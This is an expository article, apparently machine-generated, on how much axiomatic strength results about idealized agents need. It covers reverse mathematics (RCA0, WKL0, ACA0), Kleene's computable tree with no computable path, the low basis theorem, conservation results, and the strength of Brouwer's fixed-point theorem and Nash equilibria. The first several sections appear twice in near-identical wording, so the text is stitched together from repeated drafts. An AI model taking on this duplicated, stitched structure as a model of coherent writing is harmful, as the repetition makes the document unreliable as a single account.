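# How much mathematical strength results about idealized reasoning agents need

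## How the strength of a theorem is measured

Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists study idealized reasoning agents, which are decision makers with unlimited time and memory who can work out every consequence of their beliefs. The best-known result about them is John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Other results concern agents that predict one another, agents with consistent beliefs about their own beliefs, programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and agents that build successors they have grounds to trust. Many of the proofs use fixed-point theorems or compactness arguments, which construct an infinite object from infinitely many finite approximations. Some use facts about provability in a formal theory, and a few use a lot of set theory.

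If a proof that ideal agents reach equilibrium contains an infinite or non-constructive step, the result may not hold for any program, because a program has limited time and follows a finite list of instructions. Sometimes a longer proof can avoid the step. In other cases every proof needs it, and no program can produce the object that the theorem guarantees. *Reverse mathematics*, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, is the main tool for telling these cases apart. Harvey Friedman founded the subject in the mid-1970s.

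The complaint that a theorem rests on "strong assumptions" can mean four different things:

- **Choice and higher set theory.** The proof uses the axiom of choice (from any family of nonempty sets one can pick one element each), or very large infinite sets.
- **Non-constructive existence.** The proof shows that an object exists but gives no method for producing it.
- **Non-computability.** The object itself is out of reach: no program outputs it, whatever the proof looks like.
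- **Consistency strength.** An agent that reasons by proving theorems does so in some formal theory, and some theories are strong enough to prove that others are free of contradiction. The assumption then sits inside the agent and not in the mathematician's proof about it.

An existence proof can be non-constructive even when the object is computable. For example, let f(n) be 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row, and 0 otherwise. Either f is 1 everywhere, or it drops to 0 at some point and stays there. A simple program computes f in either case, so f is computable, but the argument doesn't show which program is the right one.

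### Three theories of sets of numbers

Reverse mathematics works in second-order arithmetic, a language whose only variables are for natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Other objects have to be coded as one of these. A number can code a finite list, and a set can code an infinite sequence. A real number is coded as a sequence of rationals that converges at a fixed rate, with the n-th term differing from every later one by at most 2^−n. Payoffs, mixed strategies and continuous functions have similar codes.

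What a theory can prove depends on which sets its axioms provide. The standard textbook, Simpson's *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic* (2006), ranks five theories by strength. The three weakest are RCA0, WKL0 and ACA0.

*RCA0* (for "recursive comprehension axiom") has the basic rules of addition, multiplication and order, a restricted form of induction, and one scheme for set existence. Under this scheme, a set exists if there are two searches, one that succeeds exactly when a number n is in the set and one that succeeds exactly when n is not. Membership is then computable, because if both searches run side by side, one of them must stop. The computable sets on their own satisfy every axiom of RCA0, so a theorem provable in RCA0 stays true if "set" means "computable set" throughout.

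*ACA0* (for "arithmetical comprehension axiom") adds every set that one can define by quantifying over numbers. One example is the halting set, which contains program n if there is a step at which program n has stopped. This definition uses one quantifier. Simpson shows that sets with one-quantifier definitions yield all the others, because one can use each new set to define the next.

*WKL0* lies strictly between the two. It is RCA0 plus weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A binary tree here is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of each of its members. A path is an infinite sequence whose finite initial segments all belong to the tree.

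Logicians show that a theorem needs one of these axioms by proving a *reversal*, which means adding the theorem to RCA0 and deriving the axiom. One example is the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. For each k, let c_k be the sum of 2^−n over all programs n < k that stop within k steps. A program can compute this sequence, which increases and never exceeds 2. If the sequence has a limit c, we can find out whether program n ever stops by searching for a k with c − c_k < 2^−n. If program n has not stopped within k steps, it never will, since its contribution would push the sum past c. We can therefore compute the halting set from the limit, and the theorem is equivalent to ACA0.

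Weak König's lemma is equivalent to many theorems, including the maximum principle for continuous functions on [0, 1], Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is usually used to prove Nash's result. However, Kihara (2020) points out in *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* that the approximate version of Brouwer's theorem is provable in RCA0.

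These verdicts depend on how the theorem is written down, because a claim about what a theorem needs is always about one formal version of it. In *A Practice-Based Critique of Reverse Mathematics*, Gronwald (2024) objects that the encodings are arbitrary and can give one theorem different strengths. For example, the statement that every infinite tree has an infinite path is weak König's lemma if the nodes are strings of 0s and 1s. If each node still has at most two successors but their labels can be any natural numbers, the statement is equivalent to ACA0. The strength differs because a search for a node's successors has only two places to check when the labels are 0 and 1, but may never end when the labels are arbitrary.

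### A computable tree with no computable path

Weak König's lemma fails if only computable sets exist. Stephen Kleene found the first counterexample in the early 1950s.

Suppose we number all programs 0, 1, 2, … and run each program n on its own number, n. Let A be the set of n for which the output is 0, and B the set of n for which the output is 1. If program n never stops, or stops with some other output, n is in neither set. An infinite sequence h of 0s and 1s separates A from B if h(n) = 1 for every n in A and h(n) = 0 for every n in B.

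No program computes a separating sequence. Suppose program e computed such a sequence h. Then e would stop on every input, including e itself, where its output would be h(e). If that output is 0, then e is in A, so h(e) = 1. If it is 1, then e is in B, so h(e) = 0. Both cases are contradictions.

The tree T consists of the finite binary strings not yet ruled out as the start of a separating sequence. A string τ of length k belongs to T if, for every n < k, τ(n) is 1 whenever program n on input n outputs 0 within k steps, and τ(n) is 0 whenever it outputs 1 within k steps. A program can check this condition, so T is computable. T is infinite because, for any length k, one can fill in the entries that the condition fixes and write 0 everywhere else. An infinite path satisfies the condition at every length, so the paths through T are exactly the separating sequences, none of which is computable.

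Suppose program 0 outputs 1 after three steps, program 1 runs forever, and program 2 outputs 0 after a million steps. Strings that begin with 1 occur only at lengths one and two. In the second place, both values remain possible at every length. In the third place, only strings with a 1 can be extended forever, but strings with a 0 there continue up to length 999,999. Someone who explores the tree to length 1,000 finds strings with either value in the third place and cannot yet tell that those with a 0 will stop.

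We can compute a path from the halting set. For each n, we look up whether program n stops on input n. If it does, we run it and set h(n) to a value that differs from its output; if it doesn't, we set h(n) = 0. A path seems to contain less information than the halting set, because when h(n) = 1, program n may have output 0 or may never stop, and the value of h(n) doesn't show which. This doesn't prove that paths are weaker than the halting set, since a path could encode the missing information in its other values, and some paths do. But a computable tree with no computable path always has uncountably many paths, so some of them may be weaker.

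A set has *PA degree* if it can compute a path through every infinite computable binary tree. The name comes from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. PA leaves some sentences undecided, and a completion of PA is a consistent way of deciding all of them. Any completion's decisions on the sentences "program n outputs 0 on input n" form a separating sequence. PA proves the sentence if the program outputs 0 and refutes it if the program outputs 1, so the completion decides those cases correctly. It may decide the other cases wrongly, but a separating sequence can take either value there.

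The same holds for every other infinite computable binary tree, according to *Π^0_1 Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010). The paper's alternative definitions of PA degree include one based on functions that take values 0 and 1 and differ from the output of program n on input n whenever there is one. These functions are the paths through T, so T is as hard as any such tree can be. PA degrees are also a natural measure of the strength of reflective oracles, which are devices that let agents predict one another.

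### The low basis theorem

In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that every infinite computable binary tree has a *low* path. The halting problem of a set f is to decide which programs stop if they can look up entries of f. A set is low if its halting problem is no harder than the ordinary one. A low set cannot compute the halting set, because the halting set's halting problem is strictly harder than the ordinary one.

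Before fixing the path, the proof decides whether each program halts when it can read the path. The construction starts with the given tree, T₀. At stage e, we take the strings in the current tree T_e for which program e, run on input e with access to the string, does not halt within as many steps as the string is long. If there are infinitely many, they form an infinite tree, which becomes T_{e+1}, and program e runs forever on every remaining path. If there are only finitely many, the tree stays the same, and program e halts on every remaining path. The halting set determines which case holds, because a computable binary tree is finite exactly if a search for a length with no strings ends. By compactness, some path f lies in all the trees. Retracing the construction with the halting set solves the halting problem of f.

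Applying this to the tree T gives a single low set that computes a path through every infinite computable binary tree. So PA degree, which no program has, does not require the power to solve the halting problem. Logicians also use the theorem to build a collection of sets that satisfies WKL0 but does not contain the halting set, which shows that ACA0 is strictly stronger than WKL0. Simpson adds that the only sets common to all collections satisfying WKL0 are the computable ones, so weak König's lemma requires some non-computable sets, but no particular one.

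## How the strength of a theorem is measured

Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists study idealized reasoning agents, which are decision makers with unlimited time and memory who can work out every consequence of their beliefs. The best-known result about them is John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Other results concern agents that predict one another, agents with consistent beliefs about their own beliefs, programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and agents that build successors they have reason to trust. Many of the proofs use fixed-point theorems, or compactness arguments that obtain a single infinite object from infinitely many finite approximations. Some use facts about provability in a formal theory, and a few use a lot of set theory.

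A program has limited time and follows a finite list of instructions. If a proof that ideal agents reach equilibrium contains an infinite or non-constructive step, the result may therefore not hold for any program. Sometimes a longer proof can avoid the step. In other cases every proof needs it, and no program can produce the object that the theorem guarantees. *Reverse mathematics*, the study of which axioms a theorem needs, is the main tool for telling these cases apart. Harvey Friedman founded the subject in the mid-1970s.

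The complaint that a theorem rests on "strong assumptions" can mean four different things. First, the proof may use higher set theory, especially the axiom of choice, which lets one pick an element from each set in any family of nonempty sets. Second, the proof may be non-constructive, showing that an object exists without giving a method for producing it. Third, the object itself may be non-computable, meaning that no program outputs it, regardless of how the theorem is proved. Fourth, the complaint may be about the formal theory in which the agent itself proves theorems. Such theories differ in consistency strength, meaning that in some of them one can prove that others are free of contradiction.

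A proof that an object exists can be non-constructive even when the object is computable. For example, let f(n) be 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row, and 0 otherwise. Either f is 1 everywhere or it drops to 0 at some point and stays there, so a very short program computes f. This proof is non-constructive because it gives no way to find out which program that is.

### Three theories of sets of numbers

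Reverse mathematics works in second-order arithmetic, a language whose only variables are for natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. These can code other mathematical objects. A single number can code a finite list, and a set can code an infinite sequence. A real number is coded as a sequence of rationals whose n-th term differs from every later term by at most 2^−n. Payoffs, mixed strategies and continuous functions all have codes of this kind.

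What one can prove depends on which sets the axioms provide. Simpson's *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic* (2006), the standard textbook, arranges five theories in order of strength. The weakest three are RCA0, WKL0 and ACA0.

*RCA0* (for "recursive comprehension axiom") has the basic rules of addition, multiplication and order, a restricted form of induction, and one scheme for set existence. Under this scheme, a set exists if there are two searches, one that succeeds exactly when a number n belongs to the set and one that succeeds exactly when n does not. Membership is computable because one of the two searches must stop when both are run side by side. The computable sets on their own satisfy every axiom of RCA0, so a theorem provable in RCA0 stays true if "set" means "computable set" throughout.

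*ACA0* (for "arithmetical comprehension axiom") adds every set that one can define by quantifying over numbers. One example is the halting set, which contains program n if there is a step at which program n has stopped. That definition has a single quantifier, and Simpson shows that sets with one-quantifier definitions are enough to yield all the others, because one can use each new set to define the next.

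*WKL0* lies strictly between the two. It is RCA0 plus weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A binary tree here is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of each of its members. A path is an infinite sequence whose initial segments all belong to the tree.

To show that a theorem needs one of these axioms, logicians prove a *reversal*, which derives the axiom from RCA0 plus the theorem. One example is the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. For each k, let c_k be the sum of 2^−n over all programs n < k that stop within k steps. A program can compute this sequence, which never decreases and never exceeds 2. If its limit is c, we can find out whether program n ever stops by searching for a k with c − c_k < 2^−n. If program n has not stopped within k steps, it never will,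 because adding 2^−n to c_k would give a sum greater than c. The halting set can therefore be computed from the limit, and the theorem about limits is equivalent to ACA0.

Weak König's lemma is equivalent to many theorems, including the maximum principle for continuous functions on [0, 1] and Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic. It is also equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is commonly used to prove Nash's result. However, Kihara (2020) points out in *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* that the approximate version of Brouwer's theorem is provable in RCA0.

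Each of these verdicts applies only to one formal version of a theorem. Gronwald (2024), in *A Practice-Based Critique of Reverse Mathematics*, objects that the encodings are arbitrary and that a single theorem can end up with different strengths. For example, weak König's lemma is the statement that every infinite tree whose nodes are strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path. If each node still has at most two successors but their labels may be any natural numbers, the corresponding statement is equivalent to ACA0. This version is stronger because the search for a node's successors may never end, whereas with labels 0 and 1 there are only two candidates to check.

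### A computable tree with no computable path

Weak König's lemma fails if only computable sets exist. Stephen Kleene's work in the early 1950s led to the first counterexample.

All programs can be numbered 0, 1, 2, …, with each number serving as its program's code. Let A be the set of n for which program n outputs 0 when run on input n, and let B be the set of n for which it outputs 1. If program n never stops on that input, or stops with some other output, n is in neither set. An infinite sequence h of 0s and 1s separates A from B if h(n) = 1 for every n in A and h(n) = 0 for every n in B.

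No program computes a separating sequence. Suppose program e computed such a sequence h. Then, on input e, it would stop with output h(e). If h(e) = 0, then e is in A, so h(e) = 1. If h(e) = 1, then e is in B, so h(e) = 0. Both cases are contradictions.

The tree T consists of the finite strings not yet ruled out as the start of a separating sequence. A string τ of length k belongs to T if, for every n < k, τ(n) = 1 whenever program n on input n outputs 0 within k steps, and τ(n) = 0 whenever it outputs 1 within k steps. A program can check this condition, so T is computable. T is infinite because, for any length k, one can fill in the entries that the condition fixes and write 0 everywhere else. An infinite path must meet the condition at every length, so the paths through T are exactly the separating sequences, none of which is computable.

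Suppose program 0 outputs 1 after three steps, program 1 runs forever, and program 2 outputs 0 after a million steps. Strings that begin with 1 then reach length two at most. In the second place, both values can be continued forever. In the third place, only 1 can, but strings with a 0 there continue up to length 999,999. Someone who explores the tree to length 1,000 therefore sees two branches that both seem to continue forever.

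The halting set is enough to find a path h, because it determines whether program n stops on input n. If the program stops, we run it and set h(n) to a value that differs from its output; otherwise, we set h(n) to 0. A path appears to contain less information than the halting set. When h(n) = 1, program n may have output 0 or may run forever, and we cannot tell which from that value alone. This does not prove that paths are weaker than the halting set, since a path could encode the missing information in another way, and some do. But a computable tree with infinite paths and no computable one always has uncountably many, which leaves many candidates for a weaker path.

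Logicians say that a set has *PA degree* if it can compute a path through every infinite computable binary tree. The name comes from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. PA leaves some sentences undecided, and a completion of PA is a consistent way of deciding all of them. Any completion gives a separating sequence, which records for each n whether the completion contains the sentence "program n outputs 0 on input n". PA proves this sentence if the program outputs 0 and proves its negation if the program outputs 1, so the completion decides these cases correctly. In all other cases, the completion may contain either the sentence or its negation, since both are acceptable for a separating sequence.

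Every completion of PA computes a path through every infinite computable binary tree, according to *Π^0_1 Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination* (Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare, 2010). One of the paper's alternative definitions of PA degrees, the Turing degrees of these completions, uses functions with values 0 and 1 that differ from the output of program n on input n wherever there is an output. These functions are the paths through the tree T, so finding a path through T is as hard as it can be for any infinite computable binary tree. PA degrees are also a natural measure of the strength of reflective oracles, which let agents predict one another.

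### The low basis theorem

In 1972 Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that every infinite computable binary tree has a *low* path. The halting problem of a set is to decide which programs stop if they can look up which numbers are in the set as they run. A set is low if its halting problem is no harder than the ordinary one, in which programs have nothing to look up. A low set cannot compute the halting set, because the halting set's halting problem is harder than the ordinary one.

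The proof shrinks the given tree, T₀, in stages, and stage e decides whether program e stops when it is run on input e and can look things up in the path. Stage e considers the strings σ in the current tree T_e for which program e, run on input e with σ to look things up in, has not stopped after as many steps as σ is long. If there are infinitely many such strings, they form an infinite tree, which becomes T_{e+1}, and program e runs forever on every path that remains. If there are only finitely many, the tree stays the same, and program e stops on every path that remains. The halting set is enough to tell these cases apart, because a computable binary tree is finite exactly when a search for a length with no strings ends. By compactness, some path f lies in all the trees. The halting set is therefore enough to solve the halting problem of f, by retracing the construction.

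Applying this theorem to T gives a single low set that computes a path through every infinite computable binary tree. A set can therefore have PA degree, which no computable set has, without being able to solve the halting problem. Logicians also use the theorem to build a collection of sets that satisfies WKL0 but does not contain the halting set, which shows that ACA0 is strictly stronger than WKL0. Simpson shows that the only sets common to all collections that satisfy WKL0 are the computable ones, so weak König's lemma requires some non-computable sets but no particular one.

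A low path is also *limit computable*. This means a program can keep revising its guess for each entry of the path, and each guess eventually stops changing, though nothing indicates when. Diamondstone and colleagues describe an unpublished proof from about 1969 that builds the path this way, with at most 2^(e+1) changes to the guess about whether program e stops when it consults the path.

### What a stronger theory adds

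A proof can use non-computable sets even if its conclusion is provable without them. Logicians call a theory *conservative* over a weaker one for a class of statements if every statement in that class that is provable in the stronger theory is also provable in the weaker one.

Leo Harrington proved that WKL0 is conservative over RCA0 for statements of the form "for every set X, …", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. If such a statement is not provable in RCA0, then there is a countable model of RCA0, a structure in which all its axioms hold, with a set X for which the statement fails. Harrington's method adds paths for the infinite trees until weak König's lemma holds, without adding any numbers. This preserves X and all the facts about X that quantify only over numbers. The statement therefore still fails in the resulting model of WKL0, so it is not provable in WKL0 either.

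Friedman is usually credited with the theorem that WKL0 is conservative over *primitive recursive arithmetic* for statements of the form "for every input m there is an output n such that φ(m, n)", where φ is a finite check. Primitive recursive arithmetic is a theory of the functions that can be programmed with loops whose length is set before the loop begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), the result follows from Harrington's theorem and earlier theorems by Charles Parsons and by Friedman, and Wilfried Sieg later gave an explicit procedure for turning a WKL0 proof of such a statement into a proof in the weaker theory.

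If a statement of this form is true, a program can always find n for a given m by trying 0, 1, 2, … until the check succeeds, whatever axioms were used in the proof. Conservation adds a primitive recursive bound on this search. For example, when payoffs are rational, a finite check can determine whether given rational strategies are within ε of equilibrium, so a proof in WKL0 that such strategies exist gives a primitive recursive bound on the search for them. The program may still be impractical, because towers of exponentials are also primitive recursive. Neither conservation theorem applies to the claim that every game has an exact equilibrium in real numbers, because that claim has the form "for every set there is a set".

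Consistency strength follows a different pattern from computability. The consistency of a theory is a statement about numbers, namely that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in that theory. By conservation, RCA0, WKL0 and primitive recursive arithmetic have the same consistency strength, even though weak König's lemma implies that non-computable sets exist. An agent that reasons in WKL0 therefore runs no greater risk of contradiction than one that reasons in RCA0. ACA0 is stronger, since it proves that WKL0 is consistent. It has exactly the same theorems about numbers as PA, a result that Friedman published in 1976.

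### Removing the axiom of choice

The axiom of choice is often the easiest strong assumption to remove. In the late 1930s Kurt Gödel started from ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without choice, and built the *constructible sets* in stages. Each stage adds only sets that can be defined from those already present. The stages and definitions come in a fixed order, so one can always choose the element that appears first. The axiom of choice therefore holds among the constructible sets without being assumed.

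Suppose someone uses choice to prove a statement about natural numbers. The same proof works inside the constructible sets, so the statement is true there. The constructible sets include the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, as the full universe of sets, so the statement is also true in the full universe. This argument uses only ZF, so the statement is provable in ZF.

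Joseph Shoenfield's 1961 absoluteness theorem extends the argument to many statements about sets of numbers. It covers sentences of the form "for every set of numbers X there is a set of numbers Y such that …", where the part after "such that" quantifies only over numbers. Such a sentence is true among the constructible sets exactly if it is true in the full universe. "Every finite game has an equilibrium" is a sentence of this kind once one codes payoffs and strategies as sets of numbers, so a proof of it that uses the axiom of choice can be turned into one that does not. Simpson develops counterparts of both constructions inside second-order arithmetic.

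A theorem about arbitrary topological spaces, or about uncountable families of possible agents, need not have the form this method requires, and some very general theorems are equivalent to the axiom of choice over ZF. A proof in ZF also need not be constructive. For example, the tree T has no computable path, whether or not we assume the axiom of choice.

### Constructive proofs and computable objects

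In 1967 Errett Bishop published a development of analysis that does not use the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. In Bishop's mathematics, a proof of "P or Q" must show which of them holds, and a proof that something exists must show how to find it. RCA0 looks similar because its sets can all be computable, but it keeps classical logic. Bishop never adopted the thesis that every constructive function is computable by a Turing machine, and his theorems remain true in classical mathematics.

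The intermediate value theorem shows the difference between proving that a computable solution exists and having a program that finds it. Let f be a computable continuous function on [0, 1] that is negative at 0 and positive at 1. If f is zero at some rational number, that number is a computable zero. If not, repeated halving finds one. Each step approximates f at the midpoint until its sign is clear, which must happen because the value is not 0, and then keeps the half on which the sign changes. Either way f has a computable zero, and the theorem is provable in RCA0. But no program can determine from f which case holds. If the value at a midpoint is exactly 0, closer approximations never settle its sign, and the halving never gets past that midpoint.

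The claim "every game has a computable solution" is weaker than "some program turns each game into its solution", and an agent that faces a new game needs the program. Bishop usually changes a theorem like the intermediate value theorem, either by adding a hypothesis or by asking only for a point where the function f is within ε of 0, instead of exactly 0.

Hajime Ishihara began a constructive reverse mathematics that instead measures how much excluded middle a classical theorem needs. The nLab's *reverse mathematics* page lists the principles used for this. The strongest is the limited principle of omniscience: every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. The theorem that bounded increasing sequences have limits implies this principle. Gronwald judges constructive reverse mathematics finer-grained than the classical kind, but finds that it cannot handle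 theorems whose constructive versions are different theorems by classical standards.

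## The existence of Nash equilibria

In a finite game, each of finitely many players chooses from a finite list of actions, and a table gives the payoffs for every combination of choices. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by switching. But if both players toss a fair coin, neither can gain by switching strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use *mixed strategies*, which give each action a probability.

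Nash published one proof based on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and another based on Kakutani's. An entry on the website of a proof checker, Lean's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, outlines the argument from Brouwer. For any choice of mixed strategies σ, let g_i(s) be the amount that player i would gain by switching to action s while everyone else stays put, or 0 if the switch brings no gain. The proof adds this gain to the probability of s and then rescales, so that the new probability is

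(σ_i(s) + g_i(s)) / (1 + G_i),

where G_i is the sum of player i's gains over all of i's actions.

In an equilibrium every gain is 0, so the probabilities stay as they are. Conversely, suppose the map leaves σ unchanged. Player i's expected payoff is an average over the actions that i uses, so at least one of these actions yields no more than the average and has gain 0. The map divides that action's probability by 1 + G_i. Since the probability is positive and does not change, G_i must be 0, so player i cannot gain by switching. The equilibria are therefore exactly the fixed points of a continuous map. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region (such as a triangle or a square) to itself has a fixed point. The mixed strategies form such a region, so an equilibrium exists. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*,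 used a computer to verify a proof that derives this result from Brouwer's theorem.

How strong Nash's theorem looks depends on which fixed-point theorem the proof uses. Yamazaki (2015), in *An introduction to Special Session on Professor Tanaka's Works*, reports that a variant of Kakutani's theorem, which is about maps that send each point to a set of points, is equivalent to ACA0. Brouwer's theorem needs only weak König's lemma (WKL), and most of its proof needs even less.

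### Sperner's lemma

The finite part of the proof is Sperner's lemma. It concerns a triangle with corners labelled 0, 1 and 2, cut into small triangles that meet edge to edge. Each new vertex gets one of the three labels, and a vertex on a side of the large triangle must get one of the two labels at the ends of that side. By the lemma, an odd number of the small triangles have all three labels, so at least one does.

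To see why at least one exists, we can treat each small triangle as a room, and each edge with ends labelled 0 and 1 as a door. A room with all three labels has exactly one door, and every other room has either two doors or none. The only doors to the outside are on the side between corners 0 and 1, and their number is odd because the labels along that side start at 0 and end at 1. Someone who enters from outside and keeps walking through new doors must end up either in a room with all three labels or outside again. The walks that lead back outside pair up the outer doors they use. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk must end in a room with all three labels.

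To apply the lemma to a continuous map f of the triangle, we describe each point by three non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. If f moves a point, at least one coordinate must fall, and we label the point with such a coordinate. The restriction on the sides holds because a coordinate that is 0 cannot fall. In a small triangle with all three labels, f lowers a different coordinate at each corner. The corners are close together and f is continuous, so each coordinate changes by nearly the same amount at all three. Since each coordinate falls at one corner, none can rise by much at any corner. The changes at each corner add up to 0, so none can fall by much either. All three corners are therefore approximate fixed points.

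A program may be unable to tell whether a coordinate falls or stays the same. *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (Kawai, 2026) avoids this problem with two overlapping cases. At each vertex, a program approximates the distance that f moves the point until it can confirm either that the distance is more than δ or that it is less than 2δ. If it confirms that the distance is less than 2δ at some vertex, the search has succeeded. Otherwise, the distance is more than δ at every vertex, so some coordinate falls by a definite amount at each of them and the program can assign the labels. Sperner's lemma then gives a triangle with all three labels, which is impossible if the triangles are small enough.

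How small they have to be depends on a *modulus of uniform continuity*, a rule for how close two points must be for their images to lie within a given distance of each other. For Nash's map, we can read such a rule off the payoffs. Without one, even the approximate theorem needs an additional principle. Kawai cites a proof by Wim Veldman that, for maps known only to be continuous at each point, the approximate theorem is constructively equivalent to the contrapositive of WKL.

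### From approximate to exact fixed points

An approximate fixed point may be far from any exact one. Suppose a single player chooses between payoffs of 0 and 0.001. Choosing 0 is within 0.001 of the best payoff, but it is as far as possible from the only equilibrium, which is to choose 0.001 with certainty. Brouwer, who came to reject his original theorem as non-constructive, proposed the approximate version and pointed out this limitation. Kihara adds that no algorithm can turn a sequence of ever better approximate fixed points into an approximation of an exact one.

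Textbooks usually get from approximate fixed points to an exact one by choosing a convergent subsequence, whose limit must be a fixed point. That step uses the theorem that every bounded sequence has a limit point, which is equivalent to ACA0. Shioji and Tanaka (1988) cite Friedman's work for this equivalence in *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*.

*Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter 2008) describes a tree that leads to a proof from weaker axioms. We cut the unit square into quarters, cut each quarter into quarters, and so on. For each small square, we compute a lower bound on how far f moves the points in it, with an error that shrinks from one level to the next. We discard the square if this bound is positive. At every level some square remains, because there is an approximate fixed point that f moves by less than any of the finitely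 many positive bounds found so far. The remaining squares form an infinite tree, which we can code with 0s and 1s. By WKL the tree has an infinite path, and the squares along it shrink to a fixed point of f.

To find a limit point, we have to know where a given sequence accumulates, whereas the tree proof requires only some point that is never ruled out.

### Orevkov's counterexample

In 1963 V. P. Orevkov used a computable tree with no computable path to define a computable map of the square with no computable fixed point. Potgieter gives the construction.

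Each finite string of 0s and 1s corresponds to the interval of numbers in [0, 1] whose binary expansions begin with that string. A program can list the strings at which a sequence first leaves the tree. The intervals for these strings overlap at most at their endpoints, and Potgieter splits them further to deal with the endpoints. Together they contain every computable number in [0, 1], because the binary digits of a computable number cannot form a path through the tree. Pairing the intervals in every possible way gives a list of rectangles that cover every computable point of the square.

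Orevkov then defines a map g one rectangle at a time. The map sends every point in the rectangles to the boundary of the square and fixes every point already there. Part of each new rectangle's edge is free of the earlier rectangles, so we can push the rectangle's points away from that part, onto edges where g is already defined. Finally, we rotate the square by 90 degrees. A fixed point of the combined map would have to lie on the boundary. But g fixes every boundary point and the rotation then moves it, so the combined map has no computable fixed point.

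No continuous map defined on all real points of a square can push the square onto its boundary while keeping the boundary in place. Orevkov's map exists only because the rectangles miss some non-computable points, and it has no continuous extension to the whole square. In 1985, G. Baigger modified the construction to get a map that is computable on the entire square. By Brouwer's theorem this map has fixed points, but none of them is computable, so the example does not depend on an odd definition of a computable map. Baigger's map pushes points towards a target that moves along the diagonal and converges to a non-computable point. As the target moves, the direction of the push has to turn gradually. On a line the direction cannot turn gradually, and every computable map from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point.

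Shioji and Tanaka used Orevkov's counterexample to show that Brouwer's theorem for the square is equivalent to WKL over RCA0. If some infinite binary tree has no path, Orevkov's construction gives a map of the square with no fixed point, so the theorem implies WKL. The one-dimensional theorem is already provable in RCA0. Shioji and Tanaka also found a version for compact convex sets in any finite dimension that is provable in RCA0. This is consistent with the equivalence because a convex set with more than one point contains a line segment, and the assumption that this segment is compact already implies WKL.

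Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, compared problems by whether a program that can solve one can also solve the other. They showed that in every dimension from two upwards, finding a fixed point is as hard as finding a path through an infinite binary tree, even if the map can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor greater than 1.

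### The equivalence without excluded middle

Shioji and Tanaka derive WKL by contradiction, so their proof does not show how to get a path from a fixed point. Constructive mathematicians already had an equivalence between WKL and Brouwer's theorem in Bishop's mathematics, which includes the axiom of countable choice. There, both are equivalent to the *lesser limited principle of omniscience* (LLPO), by which one can determine, for any two real numbers x and y, that x ≤ y or that y ≤ x. The intermediate value theorem is also equivalent to LLPO in this setting, even though RCA0 proves it and does not prove Brouwer's theorem. Countable choice therefore hides the difference in strength between the two theorems.

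In September 2026 Kawai proved the equivalence in EL0, a weak constructive theory that becomes RCA0 if one adds excluded middle. EL0 has a choice principle only for conditions that a program can check. LLPO does not imply WKL in EL0, because RCA0 proves LLPO but not WKL.

To derive WKL, Kawai adapts Orevkov's construction to turn any infinite binary tree into a map of the whole square. The map moves every point (x, y) for which the binary digits of both coordinates leave the tree, so at a fixed point the digits of at least one coordinate stay in the tree forever. Kawai uses LLPO, which follows from the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, to choose such a coordinate, and its digits are the path. To derive Brouwer's theorem from WKL, Kawai combines the approximate theorem with the principle that a uniformly continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum. This principle is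 equivalent to WKL in EL0, and applying it to the distance between x and f(x) gives an exact fixed point. Brouwer's theorem thus has the same strength as WKL with or without classical logic.

### Finite games

This doesn't show that Nash's theorem needs WKL, because Nash's map comes from a finite table of payoffs, and maps of this kind might be too simple to encode a tree.

If the payoffs are rational, a program with no time limit can find an exact equilibrium. It tries each of the finitely many ways to choose which actions the players use with positive probability. Each player's chosen actions must have equal expected payoffs, and no other action may have a higher one. With two players these conditions are linear, so if they have a solution, they have a rational one. With three or more players the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities, and the solution may be irrational. *The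 Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games* (Crook and Pauly, 2021) cites a 1979 result by V. Bubelis that for every algebraic number α between 0 and 1, there is a three-player game in which every equilibrium gives a certain action probability α. An algebraic number is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so a program can store it exactly as the polynomial together with an interval that contains this root and no other.

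Real-number payoffs are harder because a program can only read approximations to them. *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly 2009) shows that this is already a problem with one player and two actions. Let the payoffs be a and b, and let p be the probability of the first action. In equilibrium, p must be 1 if a > b and 0 if a < b, and it can take any value if a = b. Suppose we give a program the approximations 0, 0, 0, … for both payoffs. It must eventually output p to within 1/4, which rules out either p = 0 or p = 1. By then it has read only finitely many approximations, so a could still be slightly larger or slightly smaller than b. We can therefore make its answer wrong by choosing the remaining approximations so that a is larger if it ruled out p = 1, or b is larger if it ruled out p = 0.

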